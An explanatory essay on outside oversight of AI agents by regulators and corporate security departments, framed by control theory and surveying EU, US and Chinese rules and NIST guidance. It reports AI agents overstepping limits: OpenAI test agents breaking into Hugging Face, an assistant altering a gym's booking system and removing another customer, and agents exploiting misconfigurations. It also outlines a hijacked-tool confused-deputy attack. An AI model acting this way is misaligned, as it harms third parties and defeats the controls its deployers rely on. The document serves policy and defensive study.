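# Negative feedback on AI systems imposed by governments and corporate security departments

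## What outside correction of an AI system means

Negative feedback on an AI system is correction. Somebody compares what the system does with a standard, finds a gap and acts to narrow it. "Negative" is used in the engineering sense, meaning that the correction counteracts the error, and implies no hostility to AI. The company that built the system does much of this work by training it and testing it before release. Governments, and the security departments of organisations that use AI, correct it from outside. They did not build the system and can rarely change its inner workings, but they can restrict what it does or put pressure on its developer. The subject became more urgent in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

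### Agents, developers and deployers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing files. An agent can make a payment that a chatbot could only recommend. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the user's autonomy to choose a goal from the agent's autonomy to choose how to pursue it, which may include recruiting other AI systems. Regulation has usually assumed that a human controls the regulated activity and can explain what went wrong, an assumption that is harder to make about agents. Firms have always been responsible for what their staff do, but Reed and colleagues think the analogy between staff and agents is flawed. An agent does not reach decisions as a person does, it may accept more or less risk than its user would in ways that are hard to spot,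 and its explanations of its own decisions are unreliable.

The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a bank whose agent handles refunds. The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses "deployer" in this sense but calls the developer the "provider". Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for firms that adapt a developer's general model for a particular trade, and they call the bank the "user".

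The firms in between matter because knowledge gets lost along the chain. The developer does not know what customers will do with the model, and the bank may never hear of the failure modes the developer knows about. Reed and colleagues give three reasons: suppliers keep the information confidential, they do not know of the risk themselves, or the risk arises only when several components interact. Nobody in the chain has all the information, so an outside overseer, meaning any body that did not build the system but can restrict it or press its developer, has to work with only part of it.

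### The control loop

An office manager sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. The thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting, and switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. A heater on a timer doesn't respond to the temperature, so it can't compensate for an open window. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies the theory of feedback to AI agents, states that any system without feedback accumulates disturbances without limit unless it is stable by itself.

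Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described control in 1948 as the use of communication and feedback to steer a system towards a goal. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out what a regulator needs to succeed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) builds on both men's work and reduces control to a repeating loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A security department follows this loop when it reads an agent's log, judges that a payment broke a rule, withdraws the agent's access and checks the log again. A government regulator follows it through incident reports, an investigation and a fine, though one cycle can take years.

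The loop can break when people gather information, make decisions or intervene. Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app, and so overlooks elderly passengers who do not use the app. A regulator that learns only of the incidents developers choose to report would similarly miss the rest. Decisions fail when people have so much information that they cannot act on it. Interventions fail when they come too late or are made in the wrong place, even if they are well designed.

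Correction also has a limit that competence cannot remove. A thermostat responds to cold only after the room has become colder. Ashby showed that a regulator of this sort, which he called error-controlled, can never be perfect, because if it held the room exactly constant, it would receive no signal to act on. The better it works, the less information it receives. He did not find this alarming, since most harms come in degrees and small errors supply the information needed to prevent large ones. An animal, for example, becomes thirsty well before it would die of thirst, so it can drink in time.

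An overseer who learns from AI incidents needs small incidents to happen and needs to hear about them. If the first failure would be a catastrophe, learning from errors offers little protection. The overseer would have to prevent the failure by testing a model before release or stopping an agent's action before the agent carries it out. That requires much closer access to the system.

### Requisite variety

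Ashby's best-known result is the law of requisite variety, which he put as "only variety can destroy variety". It means that a regulator must have enough different responses to match the different kinds of trouble it faces. A heater that copes with mild weather fails in a blizzard. Chin and colleagues add that timing matters too, because a thermostat that measures the room once a year will not keep it warm, however powerful the boiler. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. A strong heater set never to run at full power is effectively a weak heater. Similarly, a regulator with the legal power to take a product off the market is effectively weak if it is unwilling to use that power.

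AI agents produce a wide variety of behaviour. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for how companies should govern them, cites a standards initiative led by NIST, the United States standards institute, which names three defining difficulties: opaque chains of decisions, behaviour that emerges among several agents, and the practical impossibility of unaided human oversight in real time. A clerk who reviews each action can only approve or reject it, and has limited time. The natural remedy is to extend the clerk's capacity with software, such as a policy engine that checks proposed actions against written rules. *The CASE Framework* criticises writers on cybernetics for stating that a controller must match the variety of what it controls while leaving the mechanism vague.

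The law is easy to overstate, because a system with few actions can still do well in a complicated environment. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an undated page from the Principia Cybernetica project, gives the example of a bacterium, which finds food and avoids poison with only two actions (moving about more or moving about less). A crude overseer can do well in a similar way. It can respond to many different faults by cutting off all of an agent's access, though this also stops any useful work the agent was doing.

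A regulator also needs some model of what it regulates, but nobody can follow everything a large AI system does. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby argued that the observer of a very large system should settle for partial knowledge that is sufficient for the purpose. Whether it is sufficient depends on which distinctions the observer keeps. Ashby gives the example of a machine with five states, some of which observers lump together. An observer who groups the states suitably sees a simpler machine that behaves predictably, while one who groups them badly sees the same machine change state for no apparent reason. An overseer of AI agents therefore needs a complete record less than it needs a record that keeps the distinctions that matter, such as who authorised an action as well as what the action was.

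### What delay does

The effect of delay is easiest to see in a toy model. Let x stand for the amount of harm above the level that society tolerates. If nobody acts, it grows by 20 per cent in each period. An overseer removes an amount equal to half the harm it has measured, but its measurements are two periods old:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.5x(t−2)

The example starts at 10, with no harm before that. The table compares this late overseer with one that applies the same correction to the current figure.

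| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction two periods late | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 12.28 | 8.74 | 3.28 | −2.20 |
| Correction without delay | 10 | 7 | 4.9 | 3.43 | 2.40 | 1.68 | 1.18 |

With the delay, harm rises by almost half before any correction arrives, then falls below zero. A negative value means the overseer is restricting conduct that does no harm. In the table, harm is down to 3.28 by period 5, but the overseer is acting on a report from period 3, when harm was 12.28, so it applies a strong correction to a problem that has mostly gone.

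Raising the correction from 0.5 to 0.8 leaves the peak at 14.4, because nothing the overseer does can take effect before period 3, and the overshoot gets much worse, reaching −9.68 in period 5. Delay thus worsens both the peak and the overshoot, so both sides of the argument over AI regulation, those who fear harm from AI and those who fear pointless rules, have a stake in reducing the delay.

The table's numbers are invented, and the model assumes that doubling a correction doubles its effect, which *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) disputes for AI regulation. Small changes in a rule may change behaviour greatly, large compliance efforts may achieve almost nothing, and companies adapt to the rules they face. Real corrections will therefore be less predictable than those in the table. Outdated information also seems to be a bigger problem in practice, since the company may have changed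 its conduct by the time the correction arrives. Reed and colleagues similarly argue, on legal grounds, that retrospective supervision becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI.

### Who stands outside the developer

Outside overseers differ in what they can sense and in what they can change.

| Overseer | What it can sense | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Hearings, research, press reports, complaints from voters | The law itself, and the powers and budgets of regulators |
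| Regulators | Documents and incident reports that companies must file, answers to formal requests | Company conduct, through orders, fines and limits on sale |
| Attorneys general (chief legal officers, in the United States of each state and of the federal government) | Consumer complaints, documents they demand in an investigation | Company conduct, through lawsuits and settlements |
| Courts | The evidence that the parties to a case put forward | Who pays for harm, and what a party must do or stop doing |
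| Security departments | Agent logs, network traffic and access records in their own organisation | An agent's permissions, tools and passwords, and often whether the organisation uses it at all |
| Auditors | Whatever records and systems the client opens to them | Little directly; others act on their findings |
| Insurers | Applications for cover, claims, records of losses | The price and conditions of cover |
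| Website owners | Automated traffic on their own sites | Whether an agent gets in |

Unlike the other sources of outside correction, the security department is part of the deployer, usually under a chief information security officer. With the right tools, it can watch an agent at work and stop it within minutes, but it can monitor only its own organisation. A regulator can compare many companies, but it works from documents, most of them written by others. Auditors, insurers and website owners have narrower roles. An insurer, for example, can make careless use of agents expensive but cannot stop an agent.

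### Correcting the agent and correcting the company

An outsider can act directly on the agent by blocking an action, revoking a password or shutting the agent down. It can also act indirectly, by putting pressure on the company that trains the model through a fine, a court order or a lost contract, and leave the company to change the model. Chin and colleagues illustrate indirect control with a delivery company that sets routes and deadlines and pays a bonus for parcels that arrive on time, while its drivers steer the trucks.

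In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) make a related distinction between control, which operates before or during a system's use and aims to prevent failure, and oversight, which reviews events afterwards or works at the level of policy. By these definitions, stopping an agent while it is acting is control, and most pressure on developers is oversight. They add that oversight meant to prevent harm needs control to work. For example, a regulator that spots a danger still depends on someone who can stop the system.

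Blocking one action leaves the model unchanged, so the same fault can turn up at the next deployer. Retraining the model can help every customer, but it is slow. Ashby described living things that survive by using two feedback loops. A fast one handles routine disturbances, and a slower one changes the organism's settings when the fast one can no longer cope. Security departments and public authorities could divide the work in a similar way, though they may not.

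Critics of regulators tend to miss one advantage of putting pressure on the company, which is that the regulator does not need to know how to train a model. Ashby described a regulator that does not know the solution but prevents the machine attached to it from settling in any bad state, so the machine keeps changing until it reaches an acceptable one. A daily fine that runs until a company complies works on the same principle. Ashby conceded that the path such a process takes is uncertain. A company, unlike a machine, may also look for a way to satisfy the regulator's measurements without reducing the harm.

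Some theorists doubt that outsiders can control an organisation at all. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec's argument that social systems follow their own internal logic and that outsiders can disturb them but not command them. Chin and colleagues reply that observing a system and shaping its conditions until it reliably moves where one wants is a form of control, though an imperfect one. That seems right, but it depends on the steering being reliable, and there is little evidence of reliable steering for AI agents. *Governance by Design* (2026) finds that public frameworks, including the AI Act, state requirements at the level of values, but that no chain of institutions carries those requirements down to the behaviour of an individual agent.

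*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scores six regulatory regimes, including those of the European Union, India and China, on how far they reach each layer of an AI system. The regimes average 2.3 on the model layer, but on the agent layer four score zero and two score one. The paper gives the example of a diagnostic system in a health centre in Karnataka, India, that has authority to order a confirmatory test without a human. The system complies with every Indian rule that applies to it, and would comply with the AI Act if its maker sold it in Europe. Using a method from safety-critical engineering, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that a system with several layers of control can become dangerous while every part of it behaves as intended.

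### Where people disagree

People who accept this still disagree about who should do the correcting. Some want binding public rules and a regulator to enforce them. Others would rely on the organisation that uses the agent, because its security department is closest to what the agent does. Some trust courts and general law, such as negligence liability, to make companies careful without a special AI law. Others would leave control mainly to developers, because they understand their models best and can retrain them.

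Much of the disagreement is about whether outsiders can see what agents do, whether anyone tells them in time when something goes wrong, which systems they have authority over, and whether they can act quickly and strongly enough to stop an agent or change a developer's conduct.

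## The case for binding public rules

The main argument for binding public rules is that a company using an AI agent pays for the staff and software that watch it but doesn't bear all the losses they could prevent. If the agent breaks into another company's computers, much of the loss falls on people who never dealt with the company that deployed it. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality. A company that considers only its own finances will buy less oversight than it would if it had to bear the whole loss, and public rules could make up the difference.

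### Why companies buy too little oversight

Suppose a company's AI agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing an incident that does $10 million of harm in total. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. Better monitoring would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent and the expected loss to $50,000, preventing $150,000 of harm a year. If the monitoring costs $60,000 a year, society gains $90,000. But if four-fifths of the harm falls on strangers, the company saves only $30,000, so it is rational for the company not to buy the monitoring.

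In general, the company buys the monitoring only if

s × Δp × H > c

where s is the share of the harm that the company bears, Δp is the fall in the chance of an incident, H is the size of the harm and c is the cost of monitoring. Society should want the monitoring whenever Δp × H > c. In the example, the two agree only if the company bears more than 40 per cent of the harm.

Bargaining will not usually close this gap. A customer can ask for safeguards and pay for them, but a stranger has no contract with the deployer and may not learn that the agent exists until after the incident. The same reasoning applies to developers. Hugging Face was a stranger in this sense when OpenAI's agents broke into it. Competition makes the problem worse, since a company that pays for more oversight than its rivals has higher costs or ships later. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco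 Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says that the pressure on AI companies to move quickly remains strong.

The argument is weaker for some harms. When an agent deletes its own deployer's database, the deployer bears the loss and has good reason to prevent it. Courts can also raise s by making companies pay for the harm they cause, which is why some people prefer liability to regulation. The usual reply is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. If an incident causes $50 billion in harm and the company is worth $5 billion, s cannot exceed 10 per cent even if every victim sues and wins. Rules that apply before the harm do not have this problem. Still, the argument establishes only that companies buy too little oversight, and a government could require the wrong kind or too much.

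### Who wants binding rules

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, comes close to making the economic argument. He told Soares that he would rather not ban research, and that Europe needs clearer rules "to disincentivize corporate irresponsibility", backed by enforcement and deterrent fines.

Other advocates base their case more on broken trust. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, signed a letter to the US Senate that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published on 16 September. The signatories want the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory, enforceable safety standards. They also want compulsory independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow.

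In November 2026 three civil-society organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) wrote an open letter to the EU's national leaders in the European Council, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they ask for full enforcement of Europe's existing rules. They also say that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results. This seems to be their most important request, because a binding duty does little if the only evidence of a breach comes from the company that would be penalised.

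OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. On 9 September 2026, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national requirements in the United States that depend on a model's capabilities and can change with the technology (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane conceded that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules for the gravest risks, and he wanted democratically accountable standards and independent verification instead. The requirements would apply only to the handful of well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems.

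It is reasonable to be suspicious when a company asks for regulation of its own industry. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked California to add rules to its AI safety law, and cited an expert who thought that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of the company's intention. Large companies can afford compliance staff that small rivals cannot. Lehane's exemption for start-ups partly addresses this worry, but a growing rival would still become subject to the rules just as it became a serious competitor. The externality argument also suggests a less cynical motive. A company that wants to spend more on safety can afford to if its competitors must spend more too. The rules could be good whichever motive the company has.

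### The two tracks of the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates some systems based on what people use them for and some models based on what they can do. The two sets of rules impose different duties, start to apply on different dates and mostly have different enforcers.

The first track covers high-risk systems, which are either standalone systems for sensitive areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, or parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The provider must prepare technical documentation, build in logging, design the system so that people can oversee it, and put it through a conformity assessment (a check that it meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale). Certain deployers must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and must send the results to the authorities.

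The second track covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Every developer of such a model must document it. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers, including possible loss of control. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission told Soares that these duties last from the start of the model's main training run until the model is retired.

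The tracks can overlap, as they do for a hiring agent. The laboratory that trained the underlying model falls under the second track. The software company that turned the model into a hiring tool is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer is its deployer. A bank's refund agent might run on the same model, but refunds are not on the list of sensitive uses, so the Act requires little of the bank. How well the Act protects strangers then depends mainly on what the laboratory has done.

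The timetable widens this difference. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for standalone systems and a year later for those inside regulated products, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products. Until December 2027, therefore, the model inside the hiring agent is subject to binding duties, but the high-risk duties on the agent itself do not yet apply.

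The Act states the duties on models in broad terms, and a Code of Practice sets out steps for meeting them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties also bind companies that do not sign. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that does not must show this some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. According to Soares, they have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

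### What the AI Office can do to a developer

The AI Office enforces the second track, and its powers over developers took effect in August 2026. They become more intrusive in this order:

1. **Information request.** The Office asks the developer for documents or answers. The first formal requests concerned protection against security threats, independent testing by outsiders and monitoring after release.
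2. **Model evaluation.** The Office obtains access to the model and tests it, or appoints independent experts to do so. It can take this step when the documents do not settle whether the developer complies, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk.
3. **Required mitigation.** The Office tells the developer to reduce a risk. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that this could include cutting off a model's internet access until the developer fixes a safety problem.
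4. **Market restriction, withdrawal or recall.** The Office limits the model's availability in the EU or has the developer take it off the market.
5. **Fine.** The Commission makes the developer pay for a breach.

In the control loop, the first two powers let the Office sense what a model does. Mitigation and restriction change the model or where people can use it, and the fine puts pressure on the company. The fine also supports the earlier powers, because the Commission can fine a developer that withholds documents or refuses access for an evaluation.

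These powers are strong on paper. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute has called information requests a necessary first step but not enough on their own. By late November 2026 the signatories of the open letter were still urging the Commission to follow its requests with the later steps. Benifei thinks the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. Pandit doubts that even a recall would resolve much, because a developer can say it has shut down the model and now uses a different one. Lawyers also disagree about how far the powers apply to models still in testing.

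### State laws in the United States

Congress has passed no comparable law, so binding rules in the United States come from the states. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists the main duties and start dates of the rules in California, New York and Illinois. Lehane describes two more California bills about the people who check AI companies.

| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | From when |
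|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Publish a safety framework, undergo an independent compliance audit each year | Audits from 2028 |
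| California SB 813 | Organisations that assess AI risks | A state process for designating qualified, independent assessors | Passed by the legislature by 9 September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration, independence, transparency and accountability | Passed by the legislature by 9 September 2026 |

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety framework, which is the developer's own account of how it will find and limit serious risks. Outsiders can then compare the developer's conduct with its promises, but a developer with a modest framework has less to live up to. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus around such frameworks, with the same priorities appearing in Michigan and Massachusetts bills and in international approaches.

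Illinois goes further by requiring companies to be audited. The two California bills address the risk that a company will choose an auditor who knows little or depends on its fees. Connecticut has done less, with rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

These laws regulate frontier developers and the people who assess them, so they do little about the deployer in the opening example. SB 53 places no obligations on a bank that monitors its refund agent carelessly. The laws may still affect the bank through contracts, and Tam advises companies that use frontier models to check their agreements with developers for new safety and reporting duties. But so far, state law addresses the externality only for the few companies that develop or assess frontier models, not the many that deploy them.

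### Bills in Congress

The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures. Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump issued in June 2026, encourages developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before a wider release. In September, six technology chiefs signed a voluntary accord with him on internal and external safety audits. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the approach he has encouraged as self-policing.

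A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would set up an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share any new model with the federal government before releasing it to the public. At the start of October, Grube (2026) reported in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* that the two senators and Andy Kim had tried to force a vote on the bill. In July, Warner had announced a Secure AI Development Act, which the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) described as combining mandatory testing before deployment with voluntary incident reports.

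Schatz is also one of four senators, two from each party, behind a narrower bill. It would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A third Senate effort would create a duty of care. Negotiators were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

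The most detailed House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced. It grew out of a broader discussion draft that he and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the July version places more duties on larger developers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer that has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months must register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), counts a model evading its developer's or user's control as a catastrophic risk.

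The bill also contains an emergency power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which sets stricter conditions. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order. This step protects a developer from a mistaken or political order, but it adds some delay when hours may matter. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker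 than the FRONTIER Act.

The November midterm elections improved the prospects for a federal law, though perhaps less than the results suggest. Democrats won at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills.

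Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December, and his office has promised comprehensive AI legislation. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told WFTV (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*) that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. Trump can veto whatever they agree on. Unless he is won over, passing a federal law in the next two years will require overriding him. With every member voting, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to do that.

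### Chinese rules

China already has binding national rules, aimed mainly at companies that offer AI services to the public. Under Article 14 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the fault, for example by further training the model itself, and report to the authorities. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

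Later rules deal with particular products. Mills describes measures in force since September 2025 that require visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, including downloaded copies. Since 15 July 2026, providers of human-like companion services have had to tell users they are dealing with an AI and have been barred from offering minors virtual intimate relationships. Providers must also complete security assessments and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

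The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 of September 2026 is the most relevant document for agents and has a section on managing their risks. Earlier versions were guidance, not law, so this version probably indicates where Chinese rules are heading more than it creates duties a regulator can enforce.

Mills describes the Chinese system as prioritising state control and social stability. The externality argument supports making companies take account of harm to others, but does not settle which effects count as harm. A government that regards dissent as harmful can use the same instruments (filing, assessment, compulsory retraining) to suppress it.

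### Europe's proposal on shopping agents

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. Article 26 would regulate agents that make contracts for consumers. According to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a summary by the law firm William Fry, consumers first using such an agent would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet certain criteria, such as a price limit, or let the agent buy without asking. They could change this choice at any time.

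Article 26(4)(b) makes an exception to that freedom. If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has some other conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. For example, an agent could reorder printer ink by itself if its provider earned money only from subscriptions, but it would have to ask first if the provider earned a commission from the ink seller.

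The market fails here because users cannot see the commission and so cannot choose an agent that better serves their interests. This is not an externality, since the person at risk is the agent's own user. The rule is more direct than most in the AI Act because it applies to a single action and a policy engine could enforce it, by holding the purchase until the consumer confirms whenever the provider has a conflict of interest.

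The proposal leaves large gaps. It excludes financial services from Article 26. National law would decide who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction, so the liable party could differ across 27 countries. William Fry doubts that the ban on manipulative design would protect an agent from instructions that a merchant hides on a product page, since the ban concerns interfaces that mislead consumers. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after it enters into force.

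### Whether rules age too quickly

Critics of AI legislation object that statutes take years to pass while the technology changes in months. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, for example, ChatGPT did not exist, and the draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations. Thresholds based on computing power could also become outdated. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, a law that starts at 10^26 operations will not cover them.

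Supporters of binding rules usually reply that a statute can set the goal and leave the technical detail to standards and codes, which are easier to revise. For example, a law can require developers to reduce systemic risk, while a code lists the tests that currently count as adequate. The EU AI Act follows this pattern and also lets the European Commission change the computing threshold without a new law.

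This reply is right but incomplete, because its supporters tend to overlook two drawbacks. Standards can be late too. According to Mills, the postponement of the high-risk duties followed industry pressure and concern about whether the supporting technical frameworks were ready, so the arrangement meant to keep the law up to date helped to delay it. Moving the detail into a code also moves the political dispute there. In March 2025, while the Code of Practice was still in draft, Benifei and Artigas (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, joined other negotiators of the AI Act in asking the Commission's vice-president to support a strong text and reject any version that did not reflect the Act's core principles. They evidently feared that the code could weaken what they had won in the statute.

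Some rules need little revision because they concern conduct rather than technology. The duty in Article 26 to ask before a purchase that involves a conflict of interest would make as much sense for an agent built in 2036 as for one built today. Rules about how developers should test models for loss of control are harder to separate from the technology, so the law will depend on codes that someone keeps up to date.

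## The case for control by the organisation that uses the agent

Inside a company, an agent can do very little without access to the company's systems. It needs an account in the payment system to pay an invoice, permission to open a folder to read a contract, and network access to email an outsider. The security department controls all of this access, so it can stop an action before the agent carries it out. This requires no new law, because companies already decide who may use their systems.

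A company's security department is better placed than any public authority to refuse a payment between the agent's request and the transfer. It also knows details that no legislator could write into a statute, such as which suppliers the company deals with and how large a normal invoice is. The department can correct a bad rule the same afternoon, so the worry that rules become outdated too quickly applies much less here.

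The argument depends on ownership, so it weakens when a company rents an agent that runs on a supplier's servers. The company still controls the accounts and data it gives the agent access to, but not the machine the agent runs on. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, wants deployers to have identity-level controls and notes that the vendor holds the records of any agent it hosts. The first point suits Parnes's interests as an executive at a security company, but the second does limit what a deployer can do alone.

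### The joint guidance of May 2026

Six government agencies from five countries endorsed much of this approach in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian agency wrote it with the national cyber security centres of the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand and two American agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA (2026) released it on 1 May.

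The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security programmes, not as a separate discipline. They particularly emphasise privilege, meaning what an agent has permission to do. In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority gets a trusted program to use its authority for them.

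The remedy is least privilege, the rule that a user or agent gets only the access its task needs, and only while it needs it. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and suggest they consider simplifying or dropping a task instead of automating it. Until standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to value reversibility above efficiency.

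The guidance is weak evidence that deployers can make agents safe for important work. The agencies recommend dozens of controls but still would not use agents for sensitive tasks. They also give no measurements of how much each control reduces risk, so the guidance reflects expert judgement rather than test results.

A small incident in August fitted their warnings. An AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the case to the guidance's section on agents that achieve a goal in unintended ways. The person harmed was another customer, and the gym was probably best placed to prevent the harm, because its booking system accepted the changes.

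### NIST's work on agent identity

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, but leave much of the engineering to others. NIST began work on this in February 2026, when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The candidates include OAuth, which lets a program act with a limited token instead of a person's password, and SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running software.

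The project listed many unsettled questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. A payroll program needs the same three databases every month, so an administrator can grant access to those and nothing else, but an agent asked to find out why costs rose might need almost anything. The project also started with agents inside an enterprise and left out those from untrusted outside sources.

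Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST received around 650 responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts such work. In August, he and a colleague used *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) to describe the problems they were seeing. NIST noted that organisations can already issue tightly scoped tokens, but that moving to modern protocols does not by itself end the habit of granting broad access by job role. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse.

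*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with ten design principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, every agent should have its own accountable identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should go into a record it cannot alter. Its permissions should not depend on what it decides to try. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published its practice guide.

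On 16 October, NIST published a separate document with the National Security Agency and CISA on incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, although deployers can use it too. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it tells them to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and to build controls accordingly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the practices are voluntary. A security department can therefore find most of the guidance it needs in official documents, but it has to combine that guidance itself.

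### Controls on a payments agent

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads about 60 invoices a day, matches them with orders and sends the money.

The security department first needs a registry that records each agent's owner, purpose and tools. The department then configures the payment system to refuse any agent that is not in the registry. The joint guidance recommends periodically comparing the registry with the agents that are running. Without this check, the registry misses any agents that people forgot to declare, as well as shadow AI, the tools that employees use without approval.

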